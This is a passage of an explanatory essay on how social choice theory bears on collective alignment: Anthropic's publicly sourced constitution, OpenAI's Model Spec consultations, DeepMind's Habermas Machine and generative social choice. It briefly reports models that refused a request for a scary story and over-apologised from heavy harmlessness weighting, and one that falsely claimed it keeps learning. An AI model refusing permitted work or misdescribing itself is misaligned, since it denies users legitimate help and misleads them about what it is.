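| Number of groups | Score with 90% agreement in each | Agreement needed in each to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

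The statement passes with three groups and fails with four, though the same share of people support it. The number of groups is not very stable in Polis, as Gelauff's recomputations showed. In the Anthropic experiment, a different number would have mattered less than the table suggests. With four groups, nearly all the scores would have been lower, but the team would still have taken the top 95 statements, so the threshold would have been lower too. The order of the statements could have changed, though, and therefore which ones were included. Anyone who used the paper's 0.723 as a standard of consensus in another consultation would be setting a much stricter test if that consultation split into four groups.

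Even with two groups, the threshold differs slightly from Anthropic's description of it as a level of consensus within both groups. Because the score is a product, strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other. A statement with 100 per cent support in one group and 73 per cent in the other passes, while one with 85 per cent in each fails by less than a thousandth.

### Merging and rewording

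Three people independently merged statements that expressed similar ideas, then settled their disagreements by consensus. For example, they formed a single principle from a ban on racist or sexist remarks, a rule against encouraging racism and a statement against discrimination by race or sexual preference. Without merging, an idea that many people had thought of separately would have appeared several times in the constitution and had more influence on training. Huang and colleagues call that extra influence arbitrary, since people may have repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version.

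An argument for keeping duplicate statements is that repetition is evidence of what is on people's minds. Anthropic admits that keeping them would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says its team debated the point and is not sure it decided correctly. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". The experiment therefore compared a constitution that stresses harmlessness through repetition with one from which the team had removed most of the repetition. The votes did not restore the emphasis, because every statement above the threshold counted equally.

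The last step was to reword the statements for the grading model, which compares two responses and therefore needs instructions in the form "Choose the response that…". The team tried to change as little as possible, but nobody voted on the final wording, and the new form can alter what a rule requires. People voted on "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity," which is a prohibition. Under the resulting principle, the grader chooses the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence in the validity of that information," even if both responses are overconfident. This change is probably unavoidable with a method that learns from comparisons.

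### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles describe behaviour to adopt rather than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's constitution has some principles with no close match in the public one, such as avoiding the impression of medical expertise and being unobjectionable if shared with children.

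To find out whether these differences matter, the team trained two models of the same size on the same data with the same settings, changing only the constitution. It also compared them with Claude Instant 1.2, a model that Anthropic had already released. The tests of ability were MMLU, which covers general knowledge and language, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For helpfulness and harmlessness, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The team converted their choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, with Claude Instant fixed at zero:

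| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The last row of the paper's table is labelled "Harmfulness", but according to the text a higher score is better. The 22-point lead is small, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic reported no significant difference on this measure in 2023, while Huang and colleagues describe the difference as only just significant.

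The models differed more clearly on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, especially for disability and physical appearance. Its constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

OpinionQA tests how closely a model's answers to opinion-survey questions resemble those of various groups of Americans. Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles resembled the public less than the other model did, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, according to Anthropic, and the change of constitution did not noticeably alter this lean.

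Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals. The public asked for an impartial AI, so the model more often declined to give a political opinion, whereas most survey respondents do give one. If they are right, the low score is not evidence that the model ignored the public. People can have strong opinions about immigration and still want a chatbot to stay out of the subject, and OpinionQA measures only how closely the model's answers resemble people's own opinions.

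None of these tests shows whether the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues say they have no direct measure of this and offer sample conversations as partial evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was not, while the other model declined to take a view on "controversial claims". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other wrote one. The public constitution includes a principle favouring the "least scary" response. This makes sense as a wish about how AI should treat people, but perhaps few of its supporters were thinking about fiction.

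Decisions that no participant saw also had large effects. Early versions of both models were so skewed toward harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, and Anthropic writes that this weighting mattered a lot more than expected. The team also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some principles that won the public vote may have had no relevant prompts and so little chance to influence the model. The company also doubts that the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers.

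### Majorities that contradict themselves

The team chose each principle in the constitution separately, and Huang and colleagues say this left trade-offs between conflicting principles "up to the model". Such conflicts are common. For example, one principle favours the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while another rules out advice on unlawful acts. When a user asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it continuously learned and improved. This reply fits the principle about learning from mistakes, but it poorly describes a model whose training had finished, and the constitution also contains several calls for truthfulness.

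Some conflicts of this kind come from vague questions, but others can arise even if every person votes carefully and holds consistent views. Suppose three people are choosing rules for a chatbot. The first proposed principle is that the AI should write any legal story an adult asks for. The second is that the AI should treat a user of unknown age as an adult. Together they imply that the AI should write a gruesome but legal story for a user of unknown age who asks for one.

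| | Write any legal story for an adult | Treat unknown age as adult | Write the gruesome story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben wants proof of age, and Carla thinks that some legal stories are too unpleasant for anyone. Each of the three people has consistent views, but a majority accepts each principle and a majority rejects what follows from the two together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It resembles a majority cycle, except that people accept or reject propositions instead of ranking alternatives.

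In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts any consistent set of views from each person, treats all people alike, and decides each proposition only from the votes on it, by the same standard for every proposition, then its results will be incomplete or inconsistent for some combinations of views. The last requirement plays much the same role as independence of irrelevant alternatives in Arrow's theorem.

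The three-person case shows why. Let the third proposition be that both principles are right. Two people accept the first principle, two accept the second, and two deny that both are right. The procedure goes by the number of people who hold each position, and that number is always two, so it must treat the three positions alike. If it accepts them all, the group holds that each principle is right and that they are not both right. If it rejects them all, the group holds that each principle is wrong and that both are right. Replacing the majority threshold with another number does not help, as long as the procedure must give an answer on every proposition.

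Anthropic's procedure did not have to settle every question. If a statement missed the threshold, the constitution did not automatically include its opposite. Participants voted on whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the two groups, so the constitution contains neither. In effect, the team avoided the theorem's conclusion by leaving some questions undecided, which is reasonable for a committee that can adjourn. But a language model will produce some response when a user describes a conflict between liberty and the common good, and even a refusal may favour one side.

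*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to choose between readings of a rule when the text and the precedents support more than one. The comparison fits this case well, except that a judge gives reasons that later judges can use or criticise. In Constitutional AI, the grading model's choices train a reward model, and the balance between two principles results from thousands of small comparisons without anyone writing it down.

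### What a higher threshold can do

One natural remedy is to accept only principles that more than two-thirds of voters support. More than one-third of voters then support both of any two accepted principles. If those voters are consistent, they also accept whatever follows from the two principles, so fewer than two-thirds can reject it, and the rejection can't pass. This rules out the contradiction among Ana, Ben and Carla.

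The more principles a conclusion depends on, the higher the threshold needed to prevent a contradiction. If it follows from m principles taken together, the threshold is m/(m + 1). Support of 85 per cent, roughly what the 0.723 cut-off required in each of two groups, is enough for up to five principles but not six. For a conclusion that depends on all 75 principles, each would need more than 98.7 per cent. The highest score in the consultation was 0.96, which corresponds to about 98 per cent in each group, so this threshold might have excluded every principle from the constitution.

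Real conclusions seldom depend on 75 principles at once, and a threshold of 85 per cent probably prevents most contradictions. But the guarantee assumes that every participant votes on every statement, and each voted on only a few dozen. It also doesn't cover principles that are consistent with each other but favour different responses. "As helpful to the user as possible" and "least scary" can both have unanimous support without contradicting each other, but someone or something still has to decide which matters more when a user wants a ghost story.

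Higher thresholds have two drawbacks. They let small groups veto proposals, so the rules provide less guidance on exactly the subjects on which people differ. They also encourage vagueness, since the easiest way to avoid opposition is to rule nothing out. The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response with the "most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Few people would object to these criteria, but people with different values would probably apply them differently. The grading model has to decide what they mean, presumably using what it learned about good qualities in earlier training, so a higher threshold for public agreement can leave more of the decision to the model.

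OpenAI calls the rules for its models the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". This is good advice for writing rules that a model can follow, but a sharper rule will usually get fewer votes.

### OpenAI asks about answers

Another way to deal with the dilemma is to hold a vote only on principles or only on behaviour. If Ana, Ben and Carla vote on the two principles and the AI works out the rest, it writes the gruesome story, but if they vote on the story itself, it doesn't. Their views are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the question also decides the result. Anthropic asked about principles and left a model to work out the behaviour. In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about behaviour and then tried to work out the principles.

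In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. All could read English, but they were allowed to write in their own languages. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. Each prompt came with four answers, three generated to cover a range of realistic views and one from the model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote their own criteria.

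Ranking specific replies avoids some of the trouble with vague principles. Someone who ranks four replies to a user in distress has to think about how the words would affect that user, and can't just approve of kindness in general. But the company chose both the prompts and the possible replies. If none of the four is what a participant wanted, the ranking shows only which one they found least bad. The explanations could reveal this if readers look for it.

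OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a language model instructed to rank the same four answers as the Spec would require. Participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If agreement means putting a pair of answers in the same order, random guessing would get 50 per cent, so 80 per cent is high but not close to complete. Agreement was strongest on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

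The 80 per cent figure does not measure public approval of the Model Spec, because participants saw only answers, which the ranker then linked to the document. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, and the ranker might have ranked the answers similarly under a rather different set of rules. Giving the same ranker a deliberately altered Spec and measuring how far the agreement falls would help test this.

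### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a language model looked for patterns in the cases where people and the ranker differed, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response if there were a hundred times as many participants.

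Both methods require guessing a general rule from judgements about particular cases, and many rules fit the same cases. If Ben and Carla both rank a refusal above the gruesome story, a drafter could conclude that the public wants age checks or that it wants less gore. Each rule would please one of them and annoy the other. Asking the participants about the draft could settle the matter, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

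The proposals then went to internal review. Staff weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not show. The company reports that it adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. Two outside summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same examples:

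| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals |
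| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

OwnYourAI presents the first of these as one of the adopted changes, so there may have been others. It is a small concession, because the old text already allowed general persuasive political content on nearly the same condition, and the new text mainly clarifies the scope. On the two subjects where many participants wanted something the company's models did not offer, OpenAI did not grant one request and deferred the other. The deferral is the milder outcome, since allowing erotica for adults was in line with OpenAI's stated intentions.

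### The power to refuse

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is a serious one. Survey participants ranked four replies to one user, so they judged whether each reply was good for that user. A persuasive message written for a single undecided voter may look harmless, or even useful, but millions of such messages could do real damage to an election, and participants were never asked about that effect. A government that received the same result from a consultation might well have refused too.

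But this argument also weakens the support OpenAI can draw from the rest of the survey. Participants judged the answers in isolation whether or not they agreed with the Spec. If such rankings are too narrow to justify a new rule, they are not much better at justifying an existing one, so the 80 per cent figure needs the same caution as the requests the company turned down. OpenAI nevertheless kept its existing rules where the public agreed with them, while proposed changes had to pass a review in which the public had no vote.

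How much the public can change also depends on the kind of rule. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override them. Defaults, such as tone or level of detail, rank lower, and users and developers can change them. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that concern higher-ranked rules. The public therefore has the most influence over settings that users can often change themselves, and the least over rules that bind everyone. This makes some sense, because the hard rules deal with dangers such as weapons, where a mistake could be very harmful. But they also determine what no user may ask for, and one might expect the public to care more about that than about tone.

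In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards much broader consultation. By March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of several ways it gathered feedback, along with online forms and published criticism, and said that many changes to the Spec had come from the public. Other changes start with problems that staff notice, new safety policies or new products. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

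Anthropic trained a model on whatever passed the threshold, so there was no negotiation over individual proposals. Participants had read that their rules would "directly instruct" an AI chatbot and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. The chatbot they instructed was a small research model. When Anthropic published the results in October 2023, Claude still ran on the constitution that employees had compiled, which Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* called unfinished and open to feedback. The company had not promised to replace that constitution based on the vote.

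## The Habermas Machine: a consensus statement chosen by simulated election

Anthropic's participants voted on statements that other participants had written, and OpenAI's ranked answers that a language model had written. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine automates the ranking too. One language model writes the alternatives, a second predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predictions. The winner is a paragraph meant to express the common ground of a small group that disagrees about a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. DeepMind named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy gives a central place to free and reasoned discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, describes the system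 and reports experiments on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, comes from social choice theory, so we can identify which of Arrow's conditions the system violates and when this would affect the result.

### From private opinions to a group statement

A typical group has five members, who never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 65 words on average. A language model trained for the task takes all five opinions as input and generates 16 candidate statements. A candidate statement is any text the system may select to represent the group.

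The second model, a reward model, takes one member's opinion and one candidate statement and predicts how strongly that member would agree with the statement. Sorting these predictions ranks the 16 candidates for each member, and the Schulze method combines the five rankings to pick a winner. The election is simulated because nobody has voted yet. The members never see the 15 losing candidates.

The system repeats the procedure to produce several winners. The members rank four, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). The Schulze method again determines the result, this time from real votes. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The first model uses the critiques to write revised candidates, which go through another simulated election and another real one. Finally, the members say whether they prefer the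 original winner or the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

Professional mediators also sometimes meet each party privately before proposing a compromise, which is called caucus mediation. This prevents confident speakers from dominating, and people may be franker when their opponents are not in the room. But participants can't question one another, which is one objection critics have to the Habermas Machine.

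### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These amateur mediators received training and could earn a large bonus by writing statements that the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent, a modest lead for the machine. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for this. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how well the statements included the minority's view.

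The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of choices. People might like a revised statement because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only one version of the system received them. Members ranked the statements from that version higher.

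Opinions also converged. Before and after the sessions, members said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. In the experiment with human mediators, opinions seemed to converge similarly when the human's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI in particular.

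The researchers also checked whether the statements ignored minorities. They used a model that represents texts as lists of numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and the revision then responds to those critiques. The measure is rough, since an opinion's position on the line explains only about 41 per cent of the variation in members' stated stances. Although the revised statements gave the minority more weight, members more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32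 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

In a final test, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved, which is some evidence that the machine was not steering people. However, with only about 125 discussions to analyse, they could have missed a modest effect.

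*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Choosing among candidate statements therefore matters at least as much as the ability to write them, so the voting rule is worth examining closely.

### The Schulze method on the 23 voters

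Among the 23 voters in the earlier example, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Schulze method deals with such cycles by counting indirect victories as well as direct ones. B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, so a path of victories leads from B to A.

A path is as strong as its weakest link, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) puts it. If N(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y, the strength of a path is the smallest N along it. One alternative ranks above another if the strongest path from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest path back:

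| Comparison | Strongest path | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | B to C to A: 13 | A to B: 12 | B above A |
| B and C | B to C: 13 | C to A to B: 12 | B above C |
| C and A | C to A: 15 | A to B to C: 12 | C above A |

B wins, followed by C and then A, and ranked pairs gives the same order. *Split Cycle* (2020) measures each link by the margin of victory instead of the number of votes, but this makes no difference when every voter ranks every alternative without ties.

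Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), he counts more than 200 organisations that use it, with over four million members in total, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the software project Debian. In simulations it nearly always elects the alternative whose worst defeat is the narrowest. It does so here by electing B, whose worst defeat is a one-vote loss to A. An alternative that beats all the others head to head always wins. At Dowding's drinks party, beer beat every other drink from the start, so it would have won with or without the extra wine and gin.

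DeepMind chose the Schulze method mainly for its independence of clones. Clones are alternatives so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under plurality, clones split the vote. If B's nine supporters divide five to four between B and a near-copy of it, A wins with eight first places. Under the Schulze method, adding the copy neither helps nor hurts B's side. This is useful here because a language model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will probably repeat itself. But the guarantee doesn't apply if the reward model predicts that someone would rank a third statement between two near-copies, perhaps because one of them is longer.

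An earlier version of the system added up predicted scores instead of using rankings, which assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's. Using rankings avoids that assumption but makes the system subject to Arrow's theorem.

### How a losing statement can decide the result

Suppose C had never been on the list. C lost anyway, and nobody has changed how they rank A against B. But without C there is no path from B to A, so A wins by 12 to 11.

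This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. DeepMind could not have avoided the violation by choosing a different rule for combining rankings, unless it accepted dictators or vetoes. The violation matters more here than in an ordinary election, where the candidates exist before the count and voters can see who is on the ballot. In the Habermas Machine, statement C is a candidate only if the model happens to write it. The same opinions could lead to a list with C on one run, which makes B the group's common ground, and a list without C on the next, which makes it A. The members could not notice this, because they never see the losing candidates.

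The model can also affect the result more simply, by leaving a statement out. This breaks none of Arrow's conditions, since his theorem takes the alternatives as given, but it probably matters more often. According to Tessler and colleagues, the system had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse, apart from a check against exact duplicates. If all 16 candidates are versions of the majority's opinion, the winner will be too, even though the Schulze method chooses fairly among them. Some theorists want a stronger guarantee, such as the proportional veto core, which would let any group of voters block a share of the possible statements in proportion to the group's size.

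Removing a losing statement can change the winner only if there is a majority cycle among the leading candidates. Otherwise one statement beats all the others, and it still beats those that remain after a loser is removed. If all rankings were equally likely, five people ranking three statements would produce a cycle in 540 of the 7,776 possible profiles, or about 7 per cent. There are 560 sets of three among sixteen candidates, although only cycles at the top matter. Real opinions are more alike than this calculation assumes, as Mackie points out about elections, so cycles should be rarer than it suggests. The *Science* article doesn't report how often they occurred, but DeepMind has published its data on participants' responses, so other researchers could look for cycles in the real rankings.

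Cycles cause a further problem in groups of five. If three statements beat all the rest but form a cycle among themselves, a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in the cycle, so five people contribute at most ten votes to them. Each majority needs at least three votes, so at least two of them must be three to two, the narrowest possible. There is then no single narrowest majority, and the Schulze method ends in a tie for first place. The group's statement therefore depends on how the tie is broken, such as by a random draw or a fixed order of candidates.

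Ties would be rarer in larger groups, which DeepMind's researchers hope to reach. In their 2026 paper they imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the tables in clusters of ten, then combine the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, but voting in stages can let a minority win, as sometimes happens in elections with districts. If each table counts as one voter in its cluster and each cluster as one voter at the end, a view can win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Careful compromise wording at the first stage might carry some of the other 784 people's opinions into later stages, but the voting rule would not ensure it.

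### Opinions along a single line

People who have deliberated together may not produce the very disorderly profiles that Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle. If they don't, the system could escape the theorem in practice, and the winner would no longer depend on which losing statements the model wrote.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences are enough. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind, each cleaner but more expensive than the one before. People who care most about the air will rank them wind, gas, coal, and people who care most about the bill will rank them coal, gas, wind. People in between will put gas first, and nobody will put it last.

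Suppose an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, and the middle voter's favourite is gas. Everyone whose favourite is gas or coal, including the middle voter, prefers gas to wind, and together they are a majority. The same argument from the other side shows that gas beats coal. So the middle voter's favourite beats every other alternative, however many there are, and removing a loser cannot change this. Black's full result is that the majority ranking contains no cycles, so head-to-head majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

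Four of the 23 voters are enough to remove this protection. With three alternatives, preferences are single-peaked only if there is at least one that nobody ranks last. Eleven voters rank A last, eight rank B last and four rank C last. The line that fits the most voters therefore has C in the middle, and it fits 19 of them. Among those 19, C beats A by 15 to 4 and B by 10 to 9, and B beats A by 11 to 8. The other four all rank A first, B second and C third. Adding their votes makes A beat B and B beat C, while C still beats A, which produces the cycle.

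In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues investigated whether deliberation makes preferences more orderly in this sense. They measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line, which is 19/23, or 0.83, in the example. They used nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people read balanced briefing material, then spent a weekend discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. The participants ranked the options on thirteen issues before and after.

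On average the measure rose by 0.101. On the ten less prominent issues, most of them about electricity supply in Texas, it rose by 0.134. On the three prominent ones, which were the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut, it fell very slightly. List and colleagues think that people had already deliberated about these subjects in everyday life, so a weekend of deliberation made little difference. But the average on these issues was only about 0.75 beforehand, below the figure for the 23 voters. Preferences were therefore not orderly enough to rule out cyclic majorities, though this does not show that there were any.

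The gains were larger among participants who finished with more knowledge of the subject, at 0.147 against 0.052 for the others. This suggests people were learning how the options relate to each other and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. Agreement about which option was best rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell on average, so it does not explain the gains. People instead came to agree on what the choice was about, such as a trade-off between cost and clean air. List calls this meta-agreement.

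It is not clear that the Habermas Machine has the same effect. The *Science* article reports that members moved to the same side of a question, which List and colleagues found to be separate from single-peakedness. It does not report whether members' rankings became single-peaked. Members also spent 15 minutes on each question rather than a weekend, and they had no discussion with each other or evidence from experts. The first simulated election uses opinions that members wrote before any exchange, so only the second could benefit from deliberation.

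The form of the questions may help make preferences single-peaked. Statements about whether to lower the voting age, for example, might fall along a line from yes to no. But the statements also differ in their reasons and conditions, and some members may prefer either a clear yes or a clear no to a muddled compromise. Those members would rank the middle of the line last, which single-peaked preferences exclude. A direct test would have members rank the same statements before and after the critiques, but in DeepMind's procedure they rank new statements each time.

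### Whether to aim at consensus

The machine returns a group statement even when the members don't agree. Rankings show only which candidate statements people prefer to others, so the Schulze method will name a winner even if every member dislikes all of them. If majority preferences form a cycle, it will name a winner even though a majority prefers another candidate. In both cases, the group receives a text that is supposed to express its common ground.

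Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this is a mistake about the purpose of deliberation. The machine must produce agreement, so the procedure cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also thinks that DeepMind has misread Habermas. The *Science* article attributes to Habermas the view that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas requires only that people who argue in good faith be open to agreement, since otherwise they are just trying to get their way. They need not reach it, and any result they do reach must remain open to challenge. The machine's participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, so they cannot challenge each other's reasons.

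Others share parts of this criticism. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, notes that the experiments did not measure whether members came to trust or respect each other, so the machine may have found a compromise in wording while leaving the conflict unchanged. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly that such tools take the politics out of public questions.

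Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* says that democracy "institutionalizes losing". After a vote of three to two, everyone knows that two people objected, and those two can try again next year. A consensus statement that begins "We believe" doesn't show whether anyone objected. This can help when five people have to work together the next morning, but a government using the statement as a record of what a population wants would need to know about the objections.

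DeepMind's researchers have answered some of this. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion, a sort of "settled disagreement", without agreeing with all of it. The 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could set the agenda for a later vote by reporting where the group agrees and where it disagrees. The paper also describes the machine's texts as proposals that people remain free to reject. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* similarly observes that one could instead prompt the model to bring out disagreement.

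This is a good answer to the claim that such a machine must hide conflict. Palomo Hernández also overstates the case a little, because members rate how far they agree with each statement as well as ranking them, so a failure to find common ground would show up in low ratings. But the answer applies less well to the system DeepMind tested than to one it might build. The researchers trained the tested system to write statements that people would endorse, and an honest description of a quarrel wins the simulated election only if the reward model predicts that members will like it. Two hostile camps may both prefer a vague sentence about balancing everyone's interests. The 2026 paper concedes that aiming for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

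If endorsing a statement as common ground means only accepting it for the sake of the conversation, a high rating is weak evidence that the group wants what the statement describes. A government could use the statement to decide what to discuss next, but would have much less reason to treat it as an instruction.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that each statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and that each clause link to the opinions behind it so that members can object if the system has misrepresented them. Another possibility is to add "no group statement" to the list that members rank. It would win whenever a majority preferred it to each of the proposed statements.

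## Representation guarantees when AI can write unlimited statements

The Habermas Machine can choose only among the 16 statements it has written, but one it didn't write might have suited the group better. Two lines of research try to prove that a result is fair compared with every statement anyone could have written. One produces a slate of statements and divides the population among them. The other looks for a single statement that no sufficiently large group has grounds to reject.

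### Two queries and a greedy procedure

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) first assume that a language model answers certain questions perfectly, and prove what a procedure could achieve with those answers. They then measure how close a real model comes. The proofs stay valid as models change, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the model's answers are.

The procedure needs two kinds of query. A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns a rating of how well the statement captures that person's view. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. For a group of 20 with r = 20, this is the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. With r = 1, it is a statement that fits one person perfectly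 but may suit nobody else.

Suppose five statements have to represent 100 people, so each should represent 20 of them. The procedure finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and so on until everyone has a statement. Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because each step takes the best option available without regard to later steps.

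Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people meets this condition if one can assign the people to the statements in equal groups without overlooking any group of people. A group is overlooked if it has at least n/k members and there is some possible statement that all of them would rate at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level.

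To prove the guarantee, suppose some 20 people would all rate a statement Z "excellent" or better. When the procedure first sets one of them aside, all 20 are still waiting, so Z is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least "excellent". The procedure chooses a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, so everyone it sets aside in that round rates their statement "excellent" or better. That includes at least one of the 20, so the group is not overlooked. Z can be any statement, including one that nobody has written.

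### What the condition demands

A slate of three statements must represent three people. Two of them want a cycle lane and approve two statements in favour of it. The third approves two statements against it. If the slate has one statement in favour and two against, everyone approves at least one statement, which satisfies an older condition called justified representation. But the slate makes opposition look like the majority view. Balance rules this slate out because each statement must be assigned to one person, so one of the two supporters is assigned a statement against the lane. That supporter is a third of the population, which is enough to claim a statement, and would approve the statement in favour that the slate left out. A slate with two statements in favour and one against satisfies balance.

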